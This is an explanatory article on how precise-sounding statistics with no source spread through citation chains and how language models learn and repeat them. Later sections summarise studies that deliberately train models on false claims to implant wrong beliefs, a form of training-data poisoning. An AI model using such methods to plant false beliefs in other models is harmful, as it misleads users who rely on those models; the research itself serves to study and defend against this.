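# How language models learn and repeat precise-sounding statistics that have no source

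## What an unsourced statistic is, and how a language model produces a number

An unsourced statistic is a specific figure that people state as fact although nobody can find a measurement or calculation behind it. It is also called a "mythical number" or "zombie statistic". Such figures can circulate for decades in textbooks, newspapers and policy papers. A well-known example is the claim that 80% of the world's biodiversity is in the care of Indigenous peoples. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that contains these figures and repeat them. They also produce exact-looking figures that no text ever contained.

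Max Singer, a founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, coined the phrase "mythical number" in a 1971 essay that Tufte (2006) reprinted in full in *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers*. Officials and research groups held that heroin addicts in New York City stole two to five billion dollars' worth of property a year. Singer added up what the city's shoplifters, burglars and muggers could plausibly take and estimated the true figure at about a tenth of that. The popular estimate was calculated, but the calculation started from an informal guess that the city had 100,000 addicts.

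### True figures and traceable figures

A figure's provenance is the record of where it came from, back to the measurement or calculation that produced it. A figure can be true or false whether or not it has provenance.

The figure of about 25 trillion red blood cells in a human body is true and traceable. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculates it by multiplying about 5 trillion cells per litre of blood by about 5 litres. Anyone with a laboratory can repeat both measurements.

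The claim that people make more than 200 food decisions a day is traceable and almost certainly wrong. It comes from a 2007 study by Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal, who asked 154 people how many such decisions they made and got an average of 14.4. They then asked separately about when, what, how much, where and with whom people ate a typical meal, multiplied the total by the number of meals, snacks and drinks, and got 226.7. *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) attributes the gap to people's known tendency to give higher totals when a question is split into parts.

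For decades neuroscientists wrote that the brain has 100 billion neurons, a figure that was roughly right but had no source. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* (2018), Suzana Herculano-Houzel recalls asking prominent colleagues who had established the number, and none of them knew. Her group's later count, published in 2009, was 86 billion. Textbooks usually added that the brain has ten glial cells (the other main type of brain cell) for every neuron. That ratio also had no source, and it was badly wrong, since the counts give about one to one.

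Sourced statistics also vary in how well their sources support them. The 86 billion figure rests on four male brains, from which Goriely calculates that the true average could lie between 73 and 99 billion. A second group, led by Roberto Lent, used the same method on five female brains and got an average of 67 billion. Lent still defends the higher figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Outsiders can debate this figure because the 2009 paper reported its sample size and spread, whereas the older figure of 100 billion comes with no data to recalculate.

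### How a model writes a figure

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that each have an entry in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The software that splits text into tokens also splits numbers, and the method varies between models. Llama 3 treats 578 as a single token, while Qwen 2 and Mistral split it into 5, 7 and 8, according to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026). Recent open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). The figure 60,000 therefore takes three tokens in some models (60, a comma, 000) and six in others.

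To continue a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything written so far. The surrounding software picks one token, either the most probable or the winner of a lottery weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole figure is the product of the steps:

P(60,000) = P(60) × P(comma, given 60) × P(000, given 60 and comma)

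If the three factors were 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the model would write 60,000 in about 40% of its answers. This random selection explains why the same question can get different figures on different days. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be stated only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The program never has to consult a table of facts during this procedure, and it may start writing a figure before it has worked out the end. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers, then tried to predict the answer from the models' internal state before it was written. They could recover all three digits when the model had to write the sum as one token. When it wrote digit by digit, they could recover only the first, and accuracy on the other two stayed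 near chance. The models had four layers and wrote sums in reverse, units first, so that no digit depended on a later one. Large models may well work further ahead, and the paper reports that models partly do so when a task requires it.

The frequency of digits in written text also affects a model's probabilities. In most real collections of numbers, smaller leading digits are more common, with about 30% of numbers beginning with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. This regularity is known as Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that digits in a large open training collection follow it closely. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained all ten digits equally often. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B wrote, rather than 10%, and 8 and 9 appeared too rarely. When the model got an answer wrong, the first wrong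 digit was even more skewed towards small values. These were arithmetic problems rather than questions of fact, but the result suggests that a model with little else to go on falls back on the digit frequencies in its training data.

### Where the probabilities come from

Most of what a model can state about the world comes from pretraining, the first stage of its training, in which it predicts each next token in a very large collection of text. For each prediction, the training software computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. The formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true, so for a given probability, the penalty is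 the same for a widely repeated statistic with no source as for a measured one. The model therefore learns to approximate how people write, including their errors.

Ordinary pretraining keeps no record of which document taught the model what, and much of the information about sources is lost before training begins. Developers usually reduce web pages to plain text, which, as *MAPLE* (2026) points out, removes the page's address and with it the identity of the outlet. They then combine the documents. For example, *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model with a fully documented training run, was trained on documents joined end to end, with a marker between them, and cut into windows of 4,096 tokens. One window can contain the end of a medical paper and the start of a blog post, and the model may use the paper when predicting the text of the post.

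The rest of the information about sources is lost when training updates the parameters. The software adds up the corrections from many windows and applies the sum to one shared set of parameters, so no parameter belongs to a single document. The model learns a citation in a text the same way it learns the other words, as something likely to come next. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) described models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they know. They needed a special training recipe, with an identifier for each document, to get a model to produce citations.

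Newer models also have this problem. *EconCausal* (2025) tested whether 19 models without web search could identify 68 economics and finance papers from the context, cause and outcome each paper studied. On average, closed commercial models got the title, an author and the journal all right 22.7% of the time, and open models 0.6%. Success at this was not consistently linked to whether a model could give the direction of the effect. A model can evidently retain a finding without its source, though some of the correct answers about direction may have come from general economic reasoning rather than memory of the paper.

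A developer can keep a record of the training text outside the model. The OPEN-1B team can regenerate its exact stream of training text from a single starting number, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's wording back to trillions of tokens of training text. Both methods require access to that text. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 models from 17 families, notes that the first Llama report named its data sources and their proportions, while later ones describe the data only in broader terms. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) warns that even when the text is available, the documents that most influenced an answer may not be the ones that support it.

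In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on example answers, people's ratings and automatic scores to turn a text predictor into an assistant. This can make the model less likely to repeat what is most common in its training text, and Kalai and colleagues credit it with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training also affects whether the model says it does not know when its probabilities are spread thinly over many figures. Most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues think favours a specific guess ("September 30") over an honest vague answer.

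Retrieval happens later still, when the user asks a question. A search engine or database returns documents, the software gives the model their text along with the question, and the model predicts an answer from both without changing its parameters. This leaves a record of which pages the software fetched, but the record goes back only one step. If a page took its figure from another page, retrieval has found a repetition of the figure and not the original measurement, if there ever was one.

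### Inherited and invented figures

Websites give many different figures for how many thoughts a person has in a day. Discover's *The 70,000 Thoughts Per Day Myth* looks for the origin of that number and also finds 15,000, 60,000 and a range of 12,000 to 50,000. Only the range ever seemed to come with a citation. PolicyViz's *Fact Checking 60,000 Thoughts* (2024) describes a search that got as far as emailing a researcher about a 2005 paper that had so far been impossible to find.

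An inherited figure is one that a model repeats from its training text or from a page it has just retrieved, such as the claim that people have 60,000 thoughts a day. If the model answers 43,700 and no text it has seen gives that as the number of daily thoughts, the figure is invented, even though the same digits will have appeared somewhere as a price or a population. The model states both figures with equal confidence, so a user can't tell which is which.

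An inherited figure may be a good measurement and an invented one may be right by luck, so either can be true. The more familiar word "hallucination" means a plausible false statement by a model. It doesn't separate the two kinds of figure, because it covers false inherited figures as well as most invented ones.

Some answers fall between them. In *Learning Chain Of Thoughts Prompts for Predicting Entities, Relations, and even Literals* (2026), a model had to estimate Gabon's economic output per head, and its reasoning placed the figure "somewhere between these two extremes", meaning two values in the data it had received. People do this too. According to a footnote in Singer's essay, the Kefauver Committee published an estimate in the early 1950s that the yearly take of gambling in the United States was $20 billion. A California commission had said $12 billion and a Chicago source $30 billion,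 and a staff member explained, "We picked $20 billion as the balance of the two."

A model trained on the figures 60,000 and 70,000 thoughts a day that answers 65,000 has done much the same. By the definition this figure is invented, since no text states it, but it is derived from existing figures and carries over their faults. Interpolating between good measurements can be a respectable way to estimate, provided that the answer presents the result as an estimate. A blend can also arise without reasoning, when random sampling produces the start of one familiar figure and the end of another.

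Inherited and invented figures go wrong for different reasons. When a model repeats a false inherited figure, it has accurately predicted what people write, and the error was already in the text. When it invents a false figure, it has guessed wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which closely matches the distribution of its training text will make errors on arbitrary facts even if that text contains no errors, so correcting the text cannot eliminate invented figures. Training a model to answer only when it is confident targets invented figures directly, but it may do little about the claim that people have 60,000 thoughts a day, which gets a high probability because so many pages repeat it.

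In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) found both faults when they searched training text for the errors of models from 2023 and 2024. Of 29 non-existent software packages that Llama-3-70B named, 21 appeared in a large web collection that stood in for its undisclosed training data. When models described meetings between historical figures who could never have met, the two names rarely appeared together in any document. The researchers also found an error that fits neither account neatly, in which the model gave a different answer even though the correct fact was in the training text. They expect that no single remedy will be enough, because retrieval could help with rare facts, but a model that states its uncertainty may be more useful when the document store lacks the answer.

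## How a figure loses its source as people cite one another

The false figures that a language model learns have usually spread among people first, through citation chains in which each author takes a claim from an earlier document. Authors often copy the number correctly but tend to leave out what was measured, where and when it was measured, and who measured it.

### The 80% biodiversity claim

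*A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples* (Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues, 2024) traces the claim that 80% of the world's biodiversity is in Indigenous peoples' territories. Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares told the environmental news site Mongabay that the project began when he wanted to use the figure in an article and could find no solid source for it. The paper's thirteen authors, three of whom are Indigenous, then searched two large databases of academic literature.

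The earliest possible source they found is a chapter by V. M. Toledo in the 2001 *Encyclopedia of Biodiversity*. Toledo reported that one or more Indigenous peoples lived in nearly 80% of the world's 136 terrestrial ecoregions, which are large areas that each have their own mix of species. An ecoregion counted whether its Indigenous inhabitants held most of the land or only a few villages, so the figure doesn't measure how much land they held or how many species lived on it.

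In 2002 the UN Commission on Sustainable Development issued a paper that credited Indigenous peoples with nurturing 80% of the world's biodiversity on their ancestral lands. If the number came from Toledo, it had changed from a share of ecoregions to a share of biodiversity. Nobody can confirm that it did, because the paper gave no source for it. Its title describes it as a dialogue paper by Indigenous people, meaning a contribution to a debate, but later authors could cite it as a UN document.

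Four more reports made similar statements without a source over the next six years. Then, in 2008, a World Bank report cited a 2005 publication by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, as its source. Judging by how often others cite it, the World Bank report did most to spread the claim among academics. The closest passage in the 2005 publication is about seven Indigenous communities in the Philippines that were "maintaining over 80 percent of the original high-biodiversity forest cover". The global claim changes the quantity again, from forest cover to biodiversity, and drops the limit to seven communities. The match is so poor that the World Bank's author may have known the figure already and looked for something to cite.

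A year later, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization said that about 80% of the world's "remaining biodiversity" was in Indigenous territories, and cited Toledo's chapter. Anyone comparing the two reports would have seen two respected institutions give the same number and cite different sources, neither of which supports it.

Authors who cited these reports for the figure were citing a citation, so they didn't have to open the documents the reports cited. By August 2024, Fernández-Llamazares and his co-authors had found the claim in 348 documents, 186 of them peer-reviewed articles. One study in a leading journal had raised the figure to 85%. The film director James Cameron had used it to promote *Avatar*, and a fact-checking service had rated it true. Only two documents questioned the claim, a blog post and a footnote in a policy brief.

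Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues also list measured figures that people could use instead. Indigenous peoples manage or hold rights over more than a quarter of the world's land, including at least 37% of what remains in a natural state. About 60% of the land mammals with reliable habitat data have more than a tenth of their range on Indigenous lands. That last figure soon lost its qualifiers too. Mongabay, covering the controversy, reported that Indigenous lands "have habitats of at least 60% of all terrestrial mammal species", leaving out both the one-tenth threshold and the restriction to species with reliable data.

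### Is the figure wrong, and should anyone have said so?

Drea Burbank, who runs the biodiversity credit company Savimbo, told Mongabay that poor evidence for the statistic "does not mean it's not true". Her point is fair, because the critique calls the claim wrong as well as baseless. It argues that biodiversity covers variety within species, between species and among ecosystems, and that nobody can divide this into units and map them. If that is right, though, a lower percentage would be as meaningless as 80%. Several scientists told Mongabay that proxies, such as the ranges of known species, would allow a rough estimate. Stuart Butchart of BirdLife International thought the share could be much lower than 80%, given how much land Indigenous peoples hold. Savimbo overlaid maps in an internal study and kept using the figure.

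Other critics accepted that the evidence was missing but objected to a public attack on a figure that helped a good cause. Indigenous advocates feared that communities would lose funding and land rights as a result, with a UN biodiversity summit only weeks away. Shankland (2024), in *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity*, did not dispute the research and objected only to the headline in *Nature*, "No basis for claim that 80% of biodiversity is found in Indigenous territories". Shankland argued that people who saw only the headline on social media would conclude that Indigenous territories don't matter much for biodiversity. Shankland would have preferred a headline saying that policymakers should replace this statistic with better-supported ones.

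Fernández-Llamazares answered that somebody with no concern for human rights would eventually have noticed the gap and used it to dismiss all the evidence on Indigenous stewardship. He called the article an attempt to defuse "a ticking bomb". I think Shankland's complaint about the headline is right as a point about communication, but it doesn't apply to the article, which offers the replacements he asks for. When Mongabay looked into it, no donor, government or NGO had publicly said whether the article affected its decisions.

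### The papers that nobody cites

Academics also repeat an unsourced statistic about their own work, that most papers are never cited. Harzing's *Myth busted* (2025) traces one version to a 1990 news item in *Science* by the journalist David Hamilton, who reported that 55% of papers from 1981 to 1985 had received no citation within five years. David Pendlebury, the analyst who had supplied the data, soon wrote to the journal to explain that these "papers" included editorials, obituaries, letters and meeting abstracts. Without such items, 22.4% of science articles from 1984 were still uncited at the end of 1988. Later authors repeated the larger figure without the five-year limit. In 2025, Örtenblad and Koris still cited Hamilton for the statement that over half of academic papers "remain uncited".

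A more extreme version, 90%, is not based on any known measurement. It appeared in the introduction to a 2007 magazine article by Lokman Meho, an expert on citation analysis. When Dahlia Remler, a professor in New York, asked where it came from, Meho replied that the magazine's editor had written that paragraph and, as far as Meho could recall, had heard the number at a lecture, but the speaker remains unknown.

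Remler told this story in a 2014 post for the LSE research blog and offered measured rates instead: 12% of medical articles go uncited, as do 27% in the natural sciences, 32% in the social sciences and 82% in the humanities. According to Harzing, these are also five-year rates. Remler's sentence doesn't mention the period, and some later authors reported the figures as shares of articles that are "never cited". Many of them also credited Remler with the data, which came from a study by Vincent Larivière and Yves Gingras. Harzing calls this an empty reference, a citation to a document that only repeats someone else's evidence. In her earlier study of claims about how often employees fail in postings abroad, nearly two thirds of the references were empty.

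Measured rates of uncited papers are far lower in management research. Baruch, Homberg and Alshaikhmubarak found that 191 of the 2,777 papers in their sample had no citations (*Are half of the published papers in top-management-journals never cited?*). Their abstract gives this as 6.5%, but 191 out of 2,777 is 6.9%.

A reference can spread even when the document it names doesn't exist. The publisher Elsevier made one up to show authors its preferred format, and by 2019 it had more than 500 citations, according to Harzing's *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019). Of the 11 recent journal articles listing it that Harzing could read, eight used it to support a statement. Language models now make up references too, but they played no part in this case.

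### How often authors check

Few people admit to citing papers they haven't read, so Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), in *Read before you cite!*, looked for evidence in misprints. They took a famous physics paper from 1973 with about 4,300 citations. In 196 of these the reference contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. An author who types a reference from the original will occasionally make a new mistake. An author who copies it from another paper's list will reproduce any mistake already there. If every different misprint stands for one author who used the original, and every repetition for one who copied, then the share who used the original is

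R = D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

where D is the number of different misprints and T the total. A fuller model, in which copiers also introduce misprints, gives 0.22 or 0.17 depending on its assumptions. Hence the much-quoted estimate that only about 20% of citers read the original.

Copying a reference is weak evidence that someone didn't read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that copying saved no effort before the internet, and that anyone who looked up the paper from a faulty reference would have noticed the fault. This reasoning applies to people who looked up the paper in order to cite it, but not to those who had read it years before and copied the details from whatever source was at hand. The method also relies on the 5% of citations that contained a misprint, and the people who wrote those may be less careful than the rest.

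The paper also underestimates how likely two authors are to make the same error by chance. It puts the odds of their independently making the same one-digit error in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000, but only 36 such errors are possible, nine wrong digits in each of four positions. Even so, chance could hardly produce 78 identical misprints.

An older study by Robert Broadus found less copying. In his book *Sociobiology*, E. O. Wilson misquoted the title of a pair of articles by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Of 148 later papers that cited both the book and the articles, 34, or 23%, repeated Wilson's error. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply in *Theory of citing* (2011) that many of the other papers may have copied the correct title from a third source. Copying is clearly common, but I wouldn't put a number on how many cited papers go unread. Finding out would be even harder today. *Leprechaun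 Hunting & Citogenesis*, an online collection of academic legends, points out that software now fills in references automatically, so misprints would become rarer even if nobody read more.

Checking claims against their cited sources is a more direct test. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that did this for about 32,000 "quotations", meaning any statements that an author attributes to a source. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong and 8.0% seriously so, usually because the source doesn't support the statement at all. In one of their examples of a minor error, an author wrote of 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s, but it varies so widely between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to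 46%.

The same two researchers had previously estimated 25.4%, in Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*. The drop came more from a change in calculation than from more accurate quotation. Many studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors often cite one reference several times. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, pointed out that researchers then multiplied this ratio by 100 and reported it as the percentage of quotations with errors. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 estimate with a better denominator, it fell to 17.0%.

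Five out of six quotations are correct even though so many authors copy, probably because an author who copies an accurate summary is accurate too. Copying spreads errors when an early citation in the chain is wrong and no later author checks the source. In a study of highly cited medical papers, Pavlovic and colleagues attributed a fifth of inaccurate citations to chains of this kind, according to the abstract reprinted in *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*.

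### Why repetition adds so little evidence

Agreement is strong evidence only when people have reached the same answer separately, so the 186 peer-reviewed articles behind the 80% claim made it look better supported than it was. Suppose a researcher who measures something is four times as likely to report a certain figure if it is true as if it is false. If three researchers measure independently and agree, their results multiply the odds that the figure is true by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If one measures and the other two copy without checking, the three publications multiply the odds by only 4, because the copies would exist whether the figure was true or not. The 80% claim doesn't get even that factor of 4, because nobody measured the share.

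A repetition does carry some weight if its author checked the source and would have left the figure out had the source not supported it. But a literature search finds only the documents that contain the figure, so it misses authors who checked and left it out. Some Indigenous leaders told Fernández-Llamazares and his co-authors that they avoid endorsing the 80% claim, and Mongabay reports that certain NGOs have long done the same. The count of 348 to two therefore exaggerates how many informed people believed the claim.

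Journalists and intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when a claim seems to have several sources but they all go back to one. Social scientists call a similar process the Woozle effect, after the story in which Winnie-the-Pooh and Piglet follow their own footprints around a clump of trees and think the added tracks on each lap come from more animals. Sometimes a copy of a claim becomes the source for the original, as when a journalist copies an unsourced sentence from Wikipedia and an editor there then cites the journalist's article.

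References can make a figure seem to have two independent sources when one source took it from the other. Harzing found a 2024 article that cites both Pendlebury and Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, for the share of uncited science papers. Garfield had taken the figure from Pendlebury.

Greenberg (2009), another study whose abstract appears in *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, mapped the literature on a disputed belief about the cause of a muscle disease. The network had 242 papers and 675 citations, but 220,553 citation paths supported the belief. A citation path is any route from one paper to another through their references, and the number of paths can grow much faster than the number of papers. If ten papers appear one after another, and each cites the original and every paper since, there are 1,023 paths back to the original. Greenberg found that papers with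 no data on the question had greatly expanded the network, while authors tended not to cite papers that weakened the belief.

### Precise numbers and round ones

An exact figure looks like the result of a measurement. Whether people trust it more than a round one seems to depend on who gives it and what the experimenter asks.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people to guess what a shop had paid for a DVD drive. On average, people guessed $8.20 below the shop's price when it was $30, but only $4.70 below when it was $29.75. The difference disappeared when a computer program supplied the price as an average of several shops. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that listeners treat precision as a hint because they assume a cooperative speaker has a reason to mention the cents. A chatbot converses like a person but is a computer program, so it isn't obvious which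 of these results would apply to it. The experiment also measured how far a number shifts a guess, not whether people believe the number.

Research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* is more closely related to trust. People judged geography "experts" to be more confident when their answers had more digits. In a price-guessing game, they preferred advice from people who suggested figures like $63 rather than $60. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* presented the lesson to financial advisers.

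The largest of these experiments suggests the opposite. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, gave 3,422 people an invented lifetime risk of kidney cancer, either 2% or a nearby figure with one to three decimal places, such as 1.9% or 2.133%. The whole number was the most believable, and 7 to 10 percentage points more people gave it a high rating. But the average difference was tiny, and most people who compared two versions found them equally believable. Decimals may suggest expertise when a person quotes a price and false exactness when a website predicts cancer, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

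The evidence on memory is more consistent. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) showed people news stories containing either exact figures, such as 41,282, or rounded ones, such as 40,000. When asked to recall the figures, people who had seen only the rounded ones were over 20 percentage points more likely to answer within 10% of the exact value. Witteman and colleagues also found that people remembered the whole-number risk best. Round figures may therefore survive better when authors write from memory, which would fit how long the claims about 80% of biodiversity and 60,000 thoughts a day have lasted. However, none of these experiments followed a number from one author to the next.

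### What corrections achieve

A correction can work well on a reader who sees it. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) showed 1,500 people one analyst's verdict on an imaginary company and asked them to estimate what share of the company's reviews were positive. Participants then learned that the verdict was about a different company, which made it irrelevant to their estimates. A verdict given alone still shifted estimates by about 1 percentage point, while one accompanied by a short story about the company shifted them by 4.2 points. This is only indirect evidence, because a verdict of "good" or "bad" is much simpler than a published statistic. But unsourced statistics often come with a story, such as one about guardians of the forest or professors whose work nobody reads, and that story may keep influencing readers after the number has been corrected.

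Many authors in a citation chain never see a correction, and some who do misread it. Harzing compared three texts that spread the myth of uncited papers with three that corrected it, and the corrections had about a quarter as many citations. Even that count was too high, because the database listed 55 citations of Garfield's correction, but 41 of the 52 that Harzing could verify were to another of his articles. Of the 15 articles that cited Remler's blog post, four reported its conclusion correctly and four cited it in support of the myth. These counts leave out authors who read a correction and dropped the claim without citing either, so we can't tell from them how far the myth would have spread without the corrections.

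Some corrections are themselves legends. According to a popular story, people overrate the iron in spinach because German chemists once misplaced a decimal point. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis* recounts how this explanation spread from a 1981 article until, in 2010, a researcher looked for the misplaced point and concluded there had never been one.

A World Bank spokesperson told Mongabay that the bank, the most influential user of the 80% claim, was phasing it out in light of 16 years of advances in research and data. The older documents still contain the figure, so new authors can still cite it from them.

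## How repetition in training text becomes a model's answer

The documents containing the 80% biodiversity claim repeat the figure hundreds of times and hardly ever include criticism of it. Training on them makes a model more likely to give the more common figure, and researchers can measure how strong this effect is. Popular myths that many authors have debunked are an important exception.

### From counts to probabilities

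Suppose the training text says how many thoughts people have a day in 100 places, and that 90 of them give 60,000 and ten give 70,000. If the model gives probability p to 60,000 and 1 − p to 70,000, its total penalty over the 100 places is

−90 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)

The total is lowest, at 32.5, when p is 0.9, the share of places that give 60,000. Raising p to 0.99 would reduce the total slightly for each of those 90 places but increase it much more for each of the other ten, bringing it to 47. In general, if a places give one figure and b places give the other, the best probability for the first is a / (a + b). Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. Real models only approximate these proportions, because they have to predict a huge variety of sentences with a limited number of parameters.

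Researchers often express a model's preference between two answers, A and B, as a log-likelihood difference:

ΔLL = ln p(A | x) − ln p(B | x)

Here x is the text before the answer. In the example above, the difference in favour of 60,000 is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Zero means the model gives the two answers equal probability, and a negative value means B is more likely. This measure can reveal a change before it shows in the answers, since after a fall from 5 to 1, A is still more likely than B but by a much smaller margin.

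An answer's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each extra token usually lowers it. "80%" may score higher than "about a quarter" partly because it is shorter. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) first took a slight preference for false answers to be real, then traced it to the false answers being about half a token shorter on average.

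The proportions also depend on context. A model may continue a motivational article with the claim that people have 60,000 thoughts a day, but continue a sceptical psychology blog by explaining that nobody knows the number. A user's plain question doesn't exactly match either text, so a small change in wording can change the answer.

The method for picking tokens can then exaggerate a small majority. If the model gives one figure a probability of 60% and another 40%, software that always picks the most probable one will produce the first figure every time.

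A model is more likely to give the true figure when the false figures in its training text differ from one another. Krestnikov points out that if half the texts give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, the right answer has a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one only 0.05. If the other half all give the same wrong answer, both answers have a probability of 0.5. Authors who copy from one another produce this kind of agreement. For the 80% claim, there isn't even a measured figure that the model could learn instead.

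### Training models on competing answers

In ordinary pretraining, models recall common facts better than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often each fact in a test set appeared in a model's training text and found that this frequency strongly predicted whether the model could recall the fact. The link appeared early in training and grew stronger. But common facts may also be easier to recall for other reasons, so researchers have trained models on contradictions they created themselves.

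*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four models with one to four billion parameters, training the finished models further on a small set of texts that gave two conflicting answers to the same question. Afterwards the two answers were almost equally probable. In the Llama model, for example, each had an average probability of about 0.40, compared with 0.65 for an answer with no conflicting alternative.

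Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59% of the combined probability that the largest model in the main experiment assigned to it and all the possible wrong solutions. It would have got 50% if only frequency mattered. The advantage disappeared when all the errors followed one consistent false rule, and it didn't return in further tests with models of up to three billion parameters. Correct solutions did have a slight advantage over a false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov can't explain why.

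Once the consistent error was more common than the truth, the models preferred it. They chose the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training examples were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that training on text favours truth as such. The small models partly filtered out unpredictable errors, and a figure that everyone repeats in the same form is very predictable.

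In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested whether repetition can displace something a model has already learned. They used continual pretraining, in which developers update a finished model by training it to predict newly collected text, on four versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 facts and gave each a true and a false answer, such as a puck or a ball for what hockey players hit, 79 or 78 for the atomic number of gold, and 1918 or 1922 for the end of the First World War. They put these answers in texts that imitated encyclopaedias, news reports, academic papers, forums and social media, and varied the share of texts that gave the false answer.

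| Share of training texts with the false answer | Share of the models' answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% and 100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

At most levels, 25 to 35% of the answers matched neither candidate. Of the rest, roughly 7 to 14% were false when 10% of the texts were false, and 36 to 51% when half were. These shares are close to those in the training text. The share of false answers may have fallen a little short of half because the models' original pretraining still favoured the true answers.

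The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for a false share of 50%, stating that shares of 50 to 100% changed more than 55% of responses from correct to false. The range of 27 to 33% in the body is the better figure for 50%, because it covers that share alone.

A model's preferences often held steady over a long stretch of training and then shifted quickly towards the false answers. When all the texts were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with about 100,000 tokens, but its settings allow up to 1,024 tokens a step, so the total could be as high as a million. Some of the abruptness may come from sorting preferences into true and false, because a log-likelihood difference that drifts steadily from 0.5 to −0.5 changes category at a single point.

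For up to about 300 steps, the models could also give a coherent explanation for a false answer. Asked to justify 4 as helium's atomic number, one wrote that "helium has 4 protons", but it has two. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has any basis for a figure beyond repetition in its training text.

The percentages don't carry over directly to a commercial model. The models were small, and their new training text contained only these 52 facts, whereas a statistic in ordinary training text is surrounded by trillions of unrelated tokens. The training also made the models much worse on a test of everyday reasoning, and later in training their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. When the researchers asked in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they gave unclear answers more often than the false one.

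### Whether it matters who makes the claim

Much larger models can also learn a false figure. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on documents that treated a falsehood as established fact. In one case the documents, all written by another language model, gave the usual oven temperature for cakes as 450°F rather than 350°F. The trained model then used the higher temperature in code for a smart oven and in an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A false figure learned in training can therefore affect a model's calculations even when the model doesn't present it as a statistic.

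Warning the models when asking the question did little to undo this. The researchers told models "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles, but for most of the 24 falsehoods this lowered the rate of false answers only slightly. The warning worked better on obvious falsehoods, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. The likelihood that the original model assigned to a falsehood predicted fairly well how firmly it would take hold. Unsourced statistics usually last because they sound plausible and contradict nothing that most people know, so they probably take hold easily in models.

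Models typically began giving false answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well, provided the total amount of training stayed the same. More varied documents helped the model apply the claim to other tasks but made little difference when it was asked about the claim directly. So when many websites copy a figure in nearly the same words, the model could learn to give that figure when asked for the percentage, while a figure that also appears in textbooks, news stories and lesson plans may influence its other answers more.

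Slocum and colleagues then attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions in one version of the documents, to believable fictional ones in another, and to nobody in particular in a third. The choice of source made no real difference to how well the model learned the falsehood. Clear, direct statements of the claim and agreement between documents mattered much more. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the researchers couldn't tell which change was responsible.

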